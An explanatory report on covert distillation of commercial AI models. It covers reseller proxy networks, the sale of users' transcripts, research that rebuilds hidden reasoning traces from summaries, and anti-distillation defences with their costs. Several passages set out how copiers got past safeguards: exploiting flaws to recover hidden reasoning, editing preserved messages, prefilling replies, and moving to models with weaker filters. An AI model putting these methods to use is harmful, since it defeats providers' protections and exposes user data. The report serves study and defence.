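In February 2026 Anthropic reported that a single network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Across the three campaigns in that announcement, Anthropic counted about 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a working programmer with a coding agent can easily send.

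Anthropic sees the station's account and server, not the person who typed the request. It describes one reseller account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer was drafting a grant application for virus research. If another had been a laboratory collecting training data, its requests would have been mixed in with the rest. Anthropic could close such an account, but that would cut off every customer, and the laboratory could continue through another account in the pool.

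A high volume of requests does not by itself point to distillation. A Chinese company used Claude to play thousands of fake people in a dating-app scam, sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, mostly through reseller networks. That is more than 15 times the total that Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek in February.

Customers can also reach Claude through cloud companies and independent routers. Suppose a laboratory divides 400,000 requests equally among Anthropic's API, two cloud platforms and a router. Each company sees only 100,000 requests and cannot check them against the others' payment and account records. The three US agencies say that some routers automatically obscure information about the user, and that the Chinese companies' systems switch to another route when a provider blocks one.

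The agencies tell providers to watch for signs that remain visible across many accounts: usage out of proportion to the subscription, new accounts that immediately run at their maximum, and traffic on the scale of a large company. These signs arise partly because a station that expects to lose an account soon has reason to use it heavily from the first day. They are more useful for identifying resellers than distillers. To find a laboratory among a reseller's customers, a provider also needs to look for the patterns that Anthropic describes, such as thousands of variations on one prompt. The agencies recommend that model companies, cloud platforms and routers compare their records, since each may see only a small part of a large campaign.

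Qian argues that both Anthropic and the White House misread this market by assuming that a few laboratories designed the proxies for distillation. This is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, whose February announcement describes commercial services with unrelated customers. The criticism applies better to the White House's reference to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". If those accounts belonged to transfer stations, many may have carried mostly ordinary programming work, so the number of accounts is a poor measure of how much distillation took place.

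### Selling the transcripts

Transfer stations could also sell records of their customers' sessions. A station has the full text of each prompt, reply and tool call in readable form while it handles a request, so it can save them. Saved coding sessions contain real tasks and customer feedback, which laboratories find hard to get.

A laboratory that buys these transcripts can train on Claude's output without sending Claude a request. Anthropic then has no account to close and no IP address to trace to the buyer. Even if Anthropic bans the station, the saved transcripts remain on sale.

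The buyer gives up the choice of questions in return, and it normally gets summaries of Claude's reasoning rather than the full traces. The station may also have secretly sent its customers' requests to a cheaper model, in which case a laboratory that bought the logs would be training on that model's answers, mislabeled as Claude's.

It is unclear how common this trade is. Qian reports that, according to several Chinese developers, stations sell cheap tokens mainly to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs. Qian's article describes systematic harvesting and sale as "unverified", but later states that users' data "demonstrably enters downstream markets". The evidence in the article does not establish the second claim. Several datasets of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning are available on Hugging Face without a clear source, and either a station or a hobbyist with an ordinary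 account may have collected them.

Low prices don't prove that stations sell logs either. The service that Okta studied attributes its 5 to 15% prices to promotional credits from cloud companies, which would let it profit without selling data. Okta also mentions the trade in prompts, but it cites Qian's article, so it doesn't independently confirm that the trade exists. Customers can't find out by testing a service, because a station can return correct answers and still store every conversation, as Wu and colleagues note.

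The most specific evidence is Anthropic's September 2026 report that some proxy networks save exchanges and sell them to laboratories. Anthropic named SenseTime as a buyer but did not name the sellers or explain how it knew. It may have learned of the purchases from SenseTime's requests, since SenseTime used Claude to write the software that processed its training data.

### The people whose accounts and data are used

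Someone who steals an API key or a session token, the data that keeps a user logged in, can use it without the owner's password, according to Gizmodo. The owner may get the bill and be held responsible for what strangers do with the model. Anthropic describes criminals who used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Resellers also route requests through companies' unprotected support chatbots, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

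Identity checks have created another group of victims. Qian heard in informal conversations that agents travel to lower-income countries to recruit people who will complete the checks in person. A similar trade grew up around Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's irises, and scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30. Qian warns that criminals could reuse a recruit's face to open fraudulent bank accounts and leave the recruit to face the legal consequences.

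Besides selling customers' conversations, a dishonest station can add its own commands to the ones a coding agent receives and runs. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study of 428 routers in which nine inserted malicious tool calls and 18 misused credentials that passed through them. Wu and colleagues confirmed no such insertions in 3,332 responses, but they used simple, self-contained requests, which may not trigger this kind of attack.

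People who use a transfer station know that they are dealing with a middleman. But DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi allegedly passed Claude the conversations of customers who had chosen a Chinese company's own model and had no reason to expect an American company to receive their data. In one case, an employee of a Chinese technology company asked what appeared to be DeepSeek to analyse internal documents. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek forwarded them to Claude, including the full specifications and strategic objectives of the company's flagship AI programme. Anthropic considers such forwarding likely to breach privacy laws and the laboratories' own terms. It could describe the documents only because it had examined them, which means that a competitor of the company has also seen them.

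## Experiments on copying reasoning that a model hides

A laboratory gets at most a summary of Claude's or GPT's reasoning, whether it uses its own accounts or a reseller's. In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues exploited a design flaw to recover hidden reasoning traces, including those they used to test Kimi K3. Google has since fixed the flaw, but Anthropic and OpenAI had only partly fixed it a month later. Mascellino (2026) reported in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* that a security firm had found a separate flaw in OpenAI's API.

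Providers can repair such flaws, but they have a harder problem if another model can read the question, answer and summary and write reasoning that works about as well for training as the real trace. Two groups, at Cornell Tech and Oxford, tested this in 2026, and both concluded that hiding the trace doesn't stop a copier. The student models they trained improved, but by less than the most quoted comparisons suggest.

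### Training a model to write the missing reasoning

*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) describes a method called trace inversion. It uses four models: the target, GPT-5.4 mini; a surrogate, which is an open model whose traces anyone can read; an inversion model, which learns to write traces; and a student.

The first stage trains the inversion model. The Cornell Tech researchers took 10,000 questions from a public dataset, along with the surrogate's traces and answers. They had another model condense each trace into a summary in OpenAI's style, which is first-person prose under bold headings. These summaries had a median length of 537 tokens, compared with 592 for GPT-5.4 mini's. For every question, the researchers then had a full trace as well as an answer and summary, which are all that a GPT customer would see.

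The inversion model, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, learned to produce the trace from the rest. For a question x, answer y, summary b and trace t, it minimises

−Σ ln p(t_j | x, y, b, t_1 … t_(j−1))

summed over every token t_j in the trace. This is the usual fine-tuning loss, with the answer and summary added to the input. Over thousands of traces, the model learns where this kind of reasoning tends to stop and check itself, which a summary often leaves out.

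In the second stage, the researchers sent GPT-5.4 mini 10,000 new questions, which cost $173. The inversion model then wrote one trace for each pair of answer and summary. In the third stage, they fine-tuned the student to produce the reconstructed trace followed by GPT's answer. They gave the student only the question as input, so it had to learn to reason towards an answer it didn't already have.

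Nobody outside OpenAI can compare these traces with the real ones, so the researchers also ran the method on DeepSeek's R1, which shows its reasoning. They measured the overlap with a token F1 score:

F1 = 2 × tokens in common / (tokens in the reconstruction + tokens in the real trace)

A 5,000-token reconstruction that shares 2,900 tokens with a real 6,000-token trace scores (2 × 2,900) / (5,000 + 6,000), or about 53%. The researchers' reconstructions also averaged about 53% when the surrogate was a much weaker model, DeepSeek's distilled student with 1.5 billion parameters.

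F1 ignores word order, and two traces about the same triangle share many words even when their reasoning differs, so a score of 53 doesn't mean that half the reasoning was right. An untrained Qwen asked to write the reasoning scored 35, and an inversion model trained on R1's own traces scored up to 64. The version with the weak surrogate is closer to the higher score. It also wrote traces of about 5,000 tokens, close to R1's 6,100, while the untrained model wrote fewer than 1,000.

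### What the students gained

The table gives MATH-500 scores for student models trained on GPT-5.4 mini's output. For comparison, two rows show the student models without further training and those trained on R1's openly available traces.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 |
| GPT's answers | 68.4 | 13.0 |
| GPT's summaries and answers | 19.8 | 16.4 |
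| Reconstructed traces, weak surrogate | 73.2 | 48.3 |
| Reconstructed traces, R1 as surrogate | 76.0 | 52.4 |
| The same, without GPT's summaries | 71.8 | 47.2 |
| R1's own traces and answers | 72.2 | 59.6 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that Llama scored 52.4% after training on reconstructed traces, compared with 16.4% after training on summaries and answers. But Llama scored 42.1% before either kind of training, so the reconstructed traces improved it by only about 10 points. The other 26 points of the gap are damage from training on GPT's visible output. Training on GPT's answers alone lowered Llama's score even further, to 13.0%. For Qwen, the summaries did most of the harm, since adding them to the answers lowered its score from 68.4% to 19.8%. One of GPT's summaries begins with a plan to "break down the steps clearly" and then mostly describes what GPT will compute. A student model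 that imitates this may learn to describe how it will solve a problem without working out the solution.

Qwen's gain is smaller still, at 4.8 points. It rose from 71.2% to 76.0%, compared with 68.4% when trained on answers alone. On a test of 500 questions, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance could account for a good part of the gain. With 15,000 training questions instead of 10,000, Qwen scored 80.8%, which is 9.6 points above the original model.

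A copier would also have to consider whether the closed model was worth attacking. R1 and GPT-5.4 mini score about the same on MATH-500, and Llama learned more from R1's freely available traces than from any traces reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini. Providers worry about cases where the target is far stronger than any open model.

The weak surrogate comes closest to that case. JEEBench is a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Qwen scored 28.3% on it before training, 19.7% after training on the weak surrogate's own traces, and 31.6% after training on traces reconstructed from GPT's output. The weak surrogate's traces therefore lowered Qwen's score when it trained on them directly, but they were still useful for training the inversion model. Most of the 12-point difference between the two trained versions of Qwen probably came from GPT's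 answers and summaries. The gain over the original Qwen, however, was about 3 points.

Reconstruction did not help with programming. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, Qwen scored 28.9% both before and after training on the R1-based reconstructions, and Llama fell from 13.1% to 10.0%. Real R1 traces also lowered Llama's score, to 9.8%, so the reconstruction probably did not cause the drop. The researchers suspect that the traces read too much like mathematics and don't fit the format the test requires. MiniMax, Moonshot and Alibaba mostly sought coding and agent skills, so this first experiment mainly tested the method on skills they sought less.

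### The risk of reasoning backwards

Reconstruction starts from a known answer, which can make the resulting traces worse for training. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-8B solve the same 935 mathematics problems in two ways. In one set, it saw only the problem. In the other, it also saw the correct answer and was told to write reasoning that reached it. They kept only traces with the right final answer and trained one copy of the model on each set.

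The copy trained on ordinary solutions scored 95.1% on MATH-500, about the same as the untouched model, while the copy trained on solutions written towards the answer scored 78.9%. On the harder AIME problems, they scored 71.7% and 44.4%. Checking final answers could not have caught the problem, because every trace in both sets was correct.

In many of the bad traces, the answer appears near the start and the rest of the reasoning justifies it. Lee and colleagues trained one group of students on traces that gave the answer in the first fifth of the reasoning and another on the rest. The first group scored 64.2% and the second 86.2%. The first group learned to give answers early in their reasoning, even on the test, where they had no answer to copy. They also failed to finish more often, on about 7% of problems.

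Most of the harm came from the instruction to reach the answer. When the researchers still showed the model the answer but told it to derive the solution first, the student scored 90.7%. When they told the model to use the answer only as a final check, the student scored 93.7%.

An inversion model is less exposed to this problem, because it learns from traces that a model wrote without being given the answer. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek had given Claude a finished response and asked for the reasoning that might have produced it, which is much closer to the harmful method. If DeepSeek trained on many such traces without filtering them, they may have been poor training data for mathematics. But the model in this experiment already solved 95% of the problems, so it had little room to improve and could get much worse. A weaker student model might still improve overall by training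 on such traces.

### Two later versions

By November 2026, other researchers had dropped the summaries altogether. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, trained one reconstruction model to work with many different teachers. They collected real traces from four open model families. For each question and answer, they also had other models invent reasoning that led to that answer. The reconstruction model then learned to prefer the real trace z⁺ to an invented one z⁻. If p is the question with its answer, R the model in training and R₀ its starting version, the loss is

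−ln σ(β [ln(R(z⁺|p) / R₀(z⁺|p)) − ln(R(z⁻|p) / R₀(z⁻|p))])

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)) and β is 0.1. At the start R equals R₀, both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. If training makes the real trace e¹⁰ times more likely and leaves the invented one unchanged, the loss falls to 0.31. That sounds like a huge change, but spread over a 5,000-token trace it raises the probability of each token by only 0.2%.

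Shen and colleagues tested the traces by training a student model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding reconstructed traces to answers from the commercial model GPT-5.6 Luna raised the student's score by 6.4 points on MATH-500 and 8.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, compared with training on the answers alone. With DeepSeek's answers, the student's score on MATH-500 rose from 15.0% before training to 33.2% with reconstructed traces and 23.0% with DeepSeek's real traces.

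Some of that improvement has little to do with reasoning. On a science test with four options per question, the untrained student scored 0.2%, while random guessing would score 25%. It evidently wasn't giving answers in a form that could be scored, and almost any fine-tuning would fix that.

The same researchers also reran trace inversion without summaries and with a smaller inversion model. This barely changed the performance of the student, which scored between 13% and 17% on MATH-500. The Cornell Tech results also got worse without summaries, with Qwen's score falling to 71.8%, less than a point above the original model's. How well trace inversion works seems to depend a good deal on the models involved and on what the provider reveals.

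*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) focuses on programming. Wang, an independent researcher, trained a model to write reasoning in the style of Alibaba's Qwen family, because the student was a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. A second model was trained to tell these traces from genuine Qwen reasoning, and its classifications were used to help train the first. Wang then took 5,000 examples from published coding sessions with Claude Fable 5, kept Claude's answers and replaced the reasoning with the first model's.

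On two sets of short Python problems, the student trained on Qwen-style reasoning scored 68.3% and 59.5%, while the one trained on the original reasoning scored 64.6% and 52.4%. Wang suspects that a student learns more easily from text that resembles the output of its own model family. With answers from GPT-6.1 Sol, trace inversion fell to 3.7% and 6.6%, while Wang's method scored about 59% and 60%.

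These figures come from single training runs, and the scores were unstable. On the first set of problems, the student trained on the original reasoning scored 66% early in training, 34% later and 65% at the end, so a final difference of 4 points is weak evidence. Wang gives no score for the model before this training. Wang also promotes a data service built on the method. It is unclear how the public dataset could contain Fable 5's full reasoning, which Anthropic hides. If the dataset contains summaries instead, Wang's method outperformed a much weaker baseline than full reasoning.

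### Why reinforcement learning changes the result

All of these experiments tested the student straight after distillation. A serious laboratory would continue with reinforcement learning, and Javaheri and colleagues at Oxford found that this can erase much of the difference between good and poor training traces. Their explanation starts from pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

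pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a student solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 0.1% of the time, and distillation changes these rates to 80% and 5%. Average accuracy falls from 45% to 42.5%, so a test at this point would make the copied text look harmful. But the student's chance of solving the hard problem at least once in 16 attempts rises from 1.6% to 56%.

This matters because a model trained with DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method learns nothing from a question when all 16 of its attempts fail. Before distillation, only about one in 60 groups of 16 attempts would contain a correct solution to the hard problem, but afterwards more than half would. Reinforcement learning can then make that solution more common and correct the slip on the easy problem.

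The two training methods behave differently because of how their losses weight rare solutions. Distillation minimises the divergence Σ q ln(q/p), where q is the teacher's probability for a solution and p is the student's. If the teacher uses an approach 10% of the time and the student uses it 0.01% of the time, that approach adds 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.0001), or about 0.69 nats, to the loss, so training pushes the student hard towards trying it. The student then spreads its attempts over everything the teacher does, including approaches it can't yet carry out reliably, and makes more mistakes.

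Reinforcement learning often maximises the average reward plus a small bonus for variety, c × H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of the student's outputs. With a reward r of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, Javaheri and colleagues show that this is equivalent to minimising the reverse divergence

Σ p ln(p/q*), with q* proportional to exp(r/c)

Here q* describes an ideal teacher that strongly favours correct answers. The loss now multiplies each term by the student's own probability p, so a method that the student tries 0.01% of the time hardly affects the loss, however good it is. Reinforcement learning concentrates on what already works and may never find the rare method. Their measurements fit this account, with distillation doing more to raise the chance of solving a problem within up to 128 attempts and reinforcement learning doing more to raise accuracy on a single attempt.

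### Reconstructed traces after reinforcement learning

The Oxford group reconstructs traces without training a model for the job, which makes its method simpler than trace inversion. It prompts Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small off-the-shelf model with 3 billion parameters, to write out the full working from the question and the summarised solution. The student is the base version of the same model.

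The first experiments used an open teacher, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, so that reconstructed traces could be compared with the full ones. The training set had about 8,000 questions. Minerva Math and MATH-500 are similar in difficulty, and GSM8K is easier.

| Training | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 |
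| Full traces | 33.4 | 13.7 | 12.4 |
| Reconstructed traces | 24.0 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| Full traces, then reinforcement learning | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 |
| Reconstructed traces, then reinforcement learning | 36.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 |

Immediately after distillation, the student trained on reconstructed traces scored lower than the other student on all three tests. After reinforcement learning, the two students scored about the same on the harder tests, averaging between 21% and 22%, compared with 16% for a model trained with reinforcement learning alone. On GSM8K, the student trained on reconstructed traces was still 12 points behind the other student, and it also scored lower than the model that had skipped distillation. A second round of distillation and reinforcement learning closed the 12-point gap.

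Reinforcement learning may also correct the habit that Lee and colleagues found, of announcing an answer and then justifying it, because it rewards a student only for answers the student reaches without help. The Oxford group saw a similar recovery in one student trained on traces that the teacher had altered to make them hard to learn from.

Two control experiments suggest that the student needed the teacher's steps, written out at length. Training on solutions that the small Llama model wrote without seeing the summaries gave no benefit after reinforcement learning. Training on the unexpanded summaries didn't help either.

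The group then repeated the experiment with three commercial models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They obtained full traces from the first two. Students trained on those traces and then with reinforcement learning averaged 29.1% for Claude and 28.8% for GPT over the three tests, compared with 24.3% for reinforcement learning alone. Javaheri and colleagues report that reconstructed traces gave similar results, though they show those scores only in a chart. They had no full traces for Gemini, so they inferred from the other cases that the method would work.

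### Small students and short traces

The student averaged 30.5% after training on full traces from the free 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, slightly higher than with either commercial teacher, Claude or GPT. The student was probably too small, or the questions too easy, for a stronger teacher to make a difference. If so, the experiment couldn't have detected much of the benefit a large laboratory would get from Claude's full reasoning.

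The questions also needed little reasoning. One asks in how many orders someone can eat three apples, two oranges and two bananas. Claude's hidden traces had a median length of only 175 tokens, about 130 words, and a summary of so short a trace can keep nearly every step. GPT-5.4 mini's traces in the Cornell Tech experiment were much longer, roughly 2,500 tokens judging by the length of the summaries and how much OpenAI compresses the traces. But no one followed that experiment with reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether models trained on reconstructed and full traces would still end up performing equally well when the reasoning is long.

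The choice of student mattered too. When the Oxford group used Qwen students, the results after reinforcement learning were the same with full traces, reconstructed traces or no distillation at all. Qwen models are known to improve under reinforcement learning even when the rewards are wrong, which makes them a poor test. Gemma and Falcon students were too weak to give useful results. The finding that full and reconstructed traces end up giving equal results therefore rests on one small Llama model.

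A reconstruction doesn't need to match the real trace to be useful. For a question about the fruit, the student can learn how to count arrangements from any correct count, even if Claude used another method. But on a problem that a frontier model solves only after many failed approaches, a short summary may leave out the idea that made the solution possible, and a small model would be unlikely to supply it. The second round of training in the Oxford experiment hints slightly at this. With harder questions and a better student, full traces led by 2.6 points on Minerva Math and 1.8 on MATH-500, where the two had been about level before.

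Javaheri and colleagues argue that summaries leak information regardless of model size, and that similar attacks would be about as feasible against agents, which produce several visible outputs along the way. But they did not train any agents, and they lacked the computing power to run reinforcement learning on models with more than 3 billion parameters. The laboratories accused of distillation have enough to do both.

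## Defences and what they cost honest users

If a copier can rebuild useful reasoning from a summary and an answer, hiding the reasoning trace is not enough. A provider can also change the text of each reply, look for patterns across related requests, or control who gets an account. All of these defences affect honest users too, because a copier's request often looks like an ordinary customer's.

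### Choosing words that spoil the training

At most points in a text, a model has several acceptable next tokens. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed shifting the teacher model's choice towards the tokens that would most harm a student model trained on them.

The provider doesn't know which student the copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. It first measures the proxy's loss on a set of solved problems and computes g, the direction in which changing the proxy's weights raises that loss fastest. It then makes a second copy of the proxy and moves its weights a tiny distance ε in that direction, which makes the copy slightly worse at solving problems. Each candidate token x gets the score

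Δ(x) = [ln p(x; damaged proxy) − ln p(x; proxy)] / ε

A positive score means that the damaged copy gives the token a higher probability than the original does. Training on that token would therefore push a student's weights in the damaging direction. The teacher picks its next token with a probability proportional to

exp(ln p_T(x) / τ + λΔ(x))

where p_T(x) is its ordinary probability for the token, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at τ = 1, their scores are −10, 20 and 0, and λ is 0.05. The new probabilities are about 0.40, 0.51 and 0.09, so the teacher now picks the second token most often.

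Directly calculating each token's effect on the student would require a separate calculation for every token in the vocabulary, whereas comparing the two copies of the proxy gives every token a score at once.

The teacher in the experiment was DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The proxy was a smaller Qwen model and the student was a Llama model, so the protection carried over to a different model family. The teacher could answer 70% of the questions correctly while writing traces that made the student worse than it was before training. Raising the sampling temperature instead, until the traces did the same damage, cut the teacher's accuracy to 20%. But 70% is still a heavy loss, because the teacher scores about 87% on the GSM8K word problems with no defence.

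### What reinforcement learning repairs

Javaheri and colleagues tested whether the damage lasts when the copier continues training the student with reinforcement learning. They set the defence to three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal value. Their main student was a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and they repeated the two milder settings with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests.

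| Student | Cut in teacher's accuracy | After distillation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no distillation | – | 24.3 | 40.3 |
| Qwen | None | 38.0 | 40.6 |
| Qwen | 10% | 34.9 | 40.8 |
| Qwen | 30% | 30.7 | 41.3 |
| Qwen | 86% | 13.1 | 34.3 |
| Llama, no distillation | – | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama | None | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Llama | 10% | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama | 30% | 14.0 | 21.4 |

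At the two milder settings, the Qwen students caught up completely. The researchers conclude that a copier who uses reinforcement learning would benefit about as much from spoiled traces as from clean ones. But the Qwen model that copied nothing also reached 40.3, so even clean traces barely helped on average. The clearest benefit was about 2.5 points on one of the three tests. Because copying helped so little, equal final scores are weak evidence that the defence fails.

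The Llama results show the opposite. Clean traces raised the final score by 3.6 points, while spoiled traces left the student 2 to 3 points below one trained on no traces, so in that case the defence still worked after reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues accept that it can sometimes work, though they suspect that the student just had a worse teacher.

Weaker settings had no effect on the Llama student, which got worse only when the teacher lost a tenth of its accuracy. A teacher that normally answers 80% of questions correctly would fall to 72%. The Oxford group thinks no provider would accept this loss, because customers would move to a competitor.

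### Copiers who choose what to learn from

Savani and colleagues' student learned from every trace equally. A copier with some solved problems at hand can do better, as Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, showed. At each training step, their student estimates how much learning from a trace would also improve its performance on the solved problems. If v_i is that estimate for trace i, the trace gets the weight

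w_i = exp(ηv_i) / Σ_j exp(ηv_j)

where η controls how selective the student is. For three traces with ηv equal to 1, 0 and −3, the weights are about 72%, 27% and 1%. The defence uses nearly the same measure to find harmful tokens, so the copier can use it to find and ignore the traces the defence has spoiled.

The researchers also designed a cheaper defence, called product of experts, which mixes the teacher's probabilities with those of a weaker proxy:

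p(x) ∝ p_T(x)^(1−γ) × p_P(x)^γ

If the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the proxy gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and γ is 0.65, the resulting probabilities are about 0.51, 0.33 and 0.16. The teacher's probabilities fall most where they most exceed the proxy's.

The table compares both defences on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Accuracy is in per cent, and time is relative to the undefended teacher.

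| Test and defence | Teacher | Student, all traces equal | Student, selective | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2 | 57 | 56.7 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82.1 | 34 | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| GSM8K, product of experts | 81.6 | 39 | 49.5 | 1.6 |
| MATH, none | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1.0 |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 3.9 |
| MATH, product of experts | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 2.3 |

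On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the ordinary student's accuracy by 23 points but the selective student's by only 5. The teacher's accuracy also fell by 5 points, so honest customers lost as much accuracy as a copier who trained the selective student. The share of wrong answers customers received rose from about 13% to 18%, and each answer took nearly three times as long to generate. A real copier could do more than reweight the traces, for example by asking new questions.

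Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the reasoning is readable. One low-value trace that Allouah and colleagues published opens with a sensible sentence about a spaceship's speed, then repeats the word "raiding" line after line. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that tests of a defence should measure whether the traces stay fluent and usable. In Allouah and colleagues' ratings, made by a Claude model, product of experts kept more of the reasoning checkable than antidistillation sampling did.

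### What counts as breaking a defence

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that judging whether a defence works requires first stating what the copier can do. They specify how many requests the copier can send, how many different questions it has, and which features the API offers.

One test of antidistillation sampling used the original models and 5,231 questions, at settings where the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy. Deleting repeated passages from the traces, which takes no extra requests, was enough to raise the student above its untrained score at every setting. When the copier could also send twice as many requests as it had questions, which let it ask again after a wrong answer, the three mildest settings gave almost no protection.

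They then used prefilling, which lets a customer write the opening of the model's reply. Starting every reply with "First" raised the student's score by about 5 more points. With enough requests, the student came close to full recovery at every setting. Anthropic removed prefilling from Claude with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so developers who had used it to keep replies in a fixed format lost it too.

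Libon and colleagues point out that honest customers also have to ask again when a defence makes the model less reliable. If a weakened model is right half the time, a customer needs two requests on average for each correct answer, so it makes little sense to assume that a copier will send only one. The copier is better placed to retry because it can choose problems with known answers and throw away wrong ones, while an honest customer usually asks because they don't know the answer.

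### Simpler changes to the text

A provider can also edit a reply after the model has written it. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine ways of doing this on 10,000 replies from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on the edited replies. The table gives the strongest version of each type. The last column is the score an honest user would get from the edited replies. The programming test is HumanEval+, a set of short Python tasks.

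| Change to the replies | Student, MATH-500 | Student, programming | Teacher, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| Free paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 |
| Wrong answers to 30% of requests | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 |
| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 |
| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 |

Deliberate wrong answers lowered the teacher's mathematics score for honest users by 18 points and the student's score by about one. Removing the working was the only change that clearly hurt the student, and it made the teacher almost useless for mathematics. This is a little odd, because deleting the working from a finished solution shouldn't change its answer. The procedure may have removed many of the answers too, in which case the student trained on faulty data. None of the changes had much effect on the student's programming, one of the skills that MiniMax, Moonshot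 and Alibaba allegedly wanted most.

The comparison may also understate what a defence can do. In the Cornell Tech experiments on rebuilding traces, a Qwen model of the same size scored 71.2% on MATH-500 with no extra training. If Jiang's student started at a similar level, even training on the undefended replies did not improve its mathematics, so a defence had little improvement to prevent.

*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes corrupting the style of the reasoning traces. The damage to student models persisted after DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, reworded the text. But copiers have better tools than DIPPER. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used Claude itself to clean up the traces it captured.

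### What a watermark can prove

A watermark makes a model's text identifiable without making it less useful for training. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half at each position, and the model slightly favours tokens from one half. In 1,000 tokens of ordinary text, about 500 come from the favoured half, with a standard deviation of about 16, so 600 would be very unlikely by chance. A student model trained on enough watermarked text can pick up the same preference, and the provider can then test for it in the student's output.

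Such a test could show that the teacher's text had reached the student, which a similar writing style alone cannot. It would not show how much the student had gained, or whether its owner ran a covert campaign, bought the transcripts or collected them from public websites. Jiang classes watermarks as a way to detect copying, not prevent it, and Javaheri and colleagues warn that such patterns often disappear when someone rephrases the text. A copier who has another model rewrite every reasoning trace may therefore remove the evidence while keeping most of the value. A light watermark has almost no effect on honest users, though.

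### Measures already in use

Besides guarding against distillation, the reasoning summaries that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return keep a model from repeating passwords or API keys that appear in its hidden reasoning. But customers see less of why an agent made a decision, even though they pay for the hidden tokens.

According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code revealed another measure, in which Anthropic's API silently added descriptions of nonexistent tools to the model's instructions. Anyone copying the model by recording such a session would also collect the fake tools, and a student model trained on the recording might learn to call them.

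Anthropic introduced a further restriction, called preserved thinking, with Claude Fable 5.1. Customers can't read Claude's encrypted reasoning, but their software sends it back with the earlier messages when a conversation continues. A copier can edit those messages to try to get Claude to write out the reasoning. Anthropic now stops new API accounts from changing the system prompt, tools or messages that precede the reasoning.

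OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes a similar weakness. The operators manipulated exchanges with the model so that it would reproduce its protected reasoning. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database.

Preserved thinking is likely to inconvenience developers whose agents shorten old messages to save tokens or change tools partway through a task. Anthropic limits the disruption by applying the rule only to new accounts. Developers with older accounts can still make these changes, which probably makes those accounts more valuable to resellers.

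### Blocking a topic

Blocking a whole subject is cruder, but it appears to have worked at least once. Anthropic says that in the case it calls GTG-16006, Claude Fable's cybersecurity safeguards made Zhipu give up on that model as a source of hacking data.

Zhipu's employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US laboratory's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. The block protected Fable but did not end the campaign. It would have been more effective if every comparable model had blocked the same requests.

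Javaheri and colleagues consider this trade-off sensible for cybersecurity, where the answers themselves can be dangerous. It still shuts out people who test systems to protect them. Anthropic describes the same problem in biology, where it says filters cannot reliably identify a highly technical user's intent, so it gives vetted users access to the strongest capabilities. A provider can't block general reasoning or programming in the same way, because most of its customers pay for those subjects.

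### Recognising a campaign

Anthropic uses classifiers (models trained to sort requests) to look for signs of extraction. When it is confident that a set of requests belongs to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts that sent them. It also tries to trace groups of suspicious accounts to one organisation so that it can act against them all.

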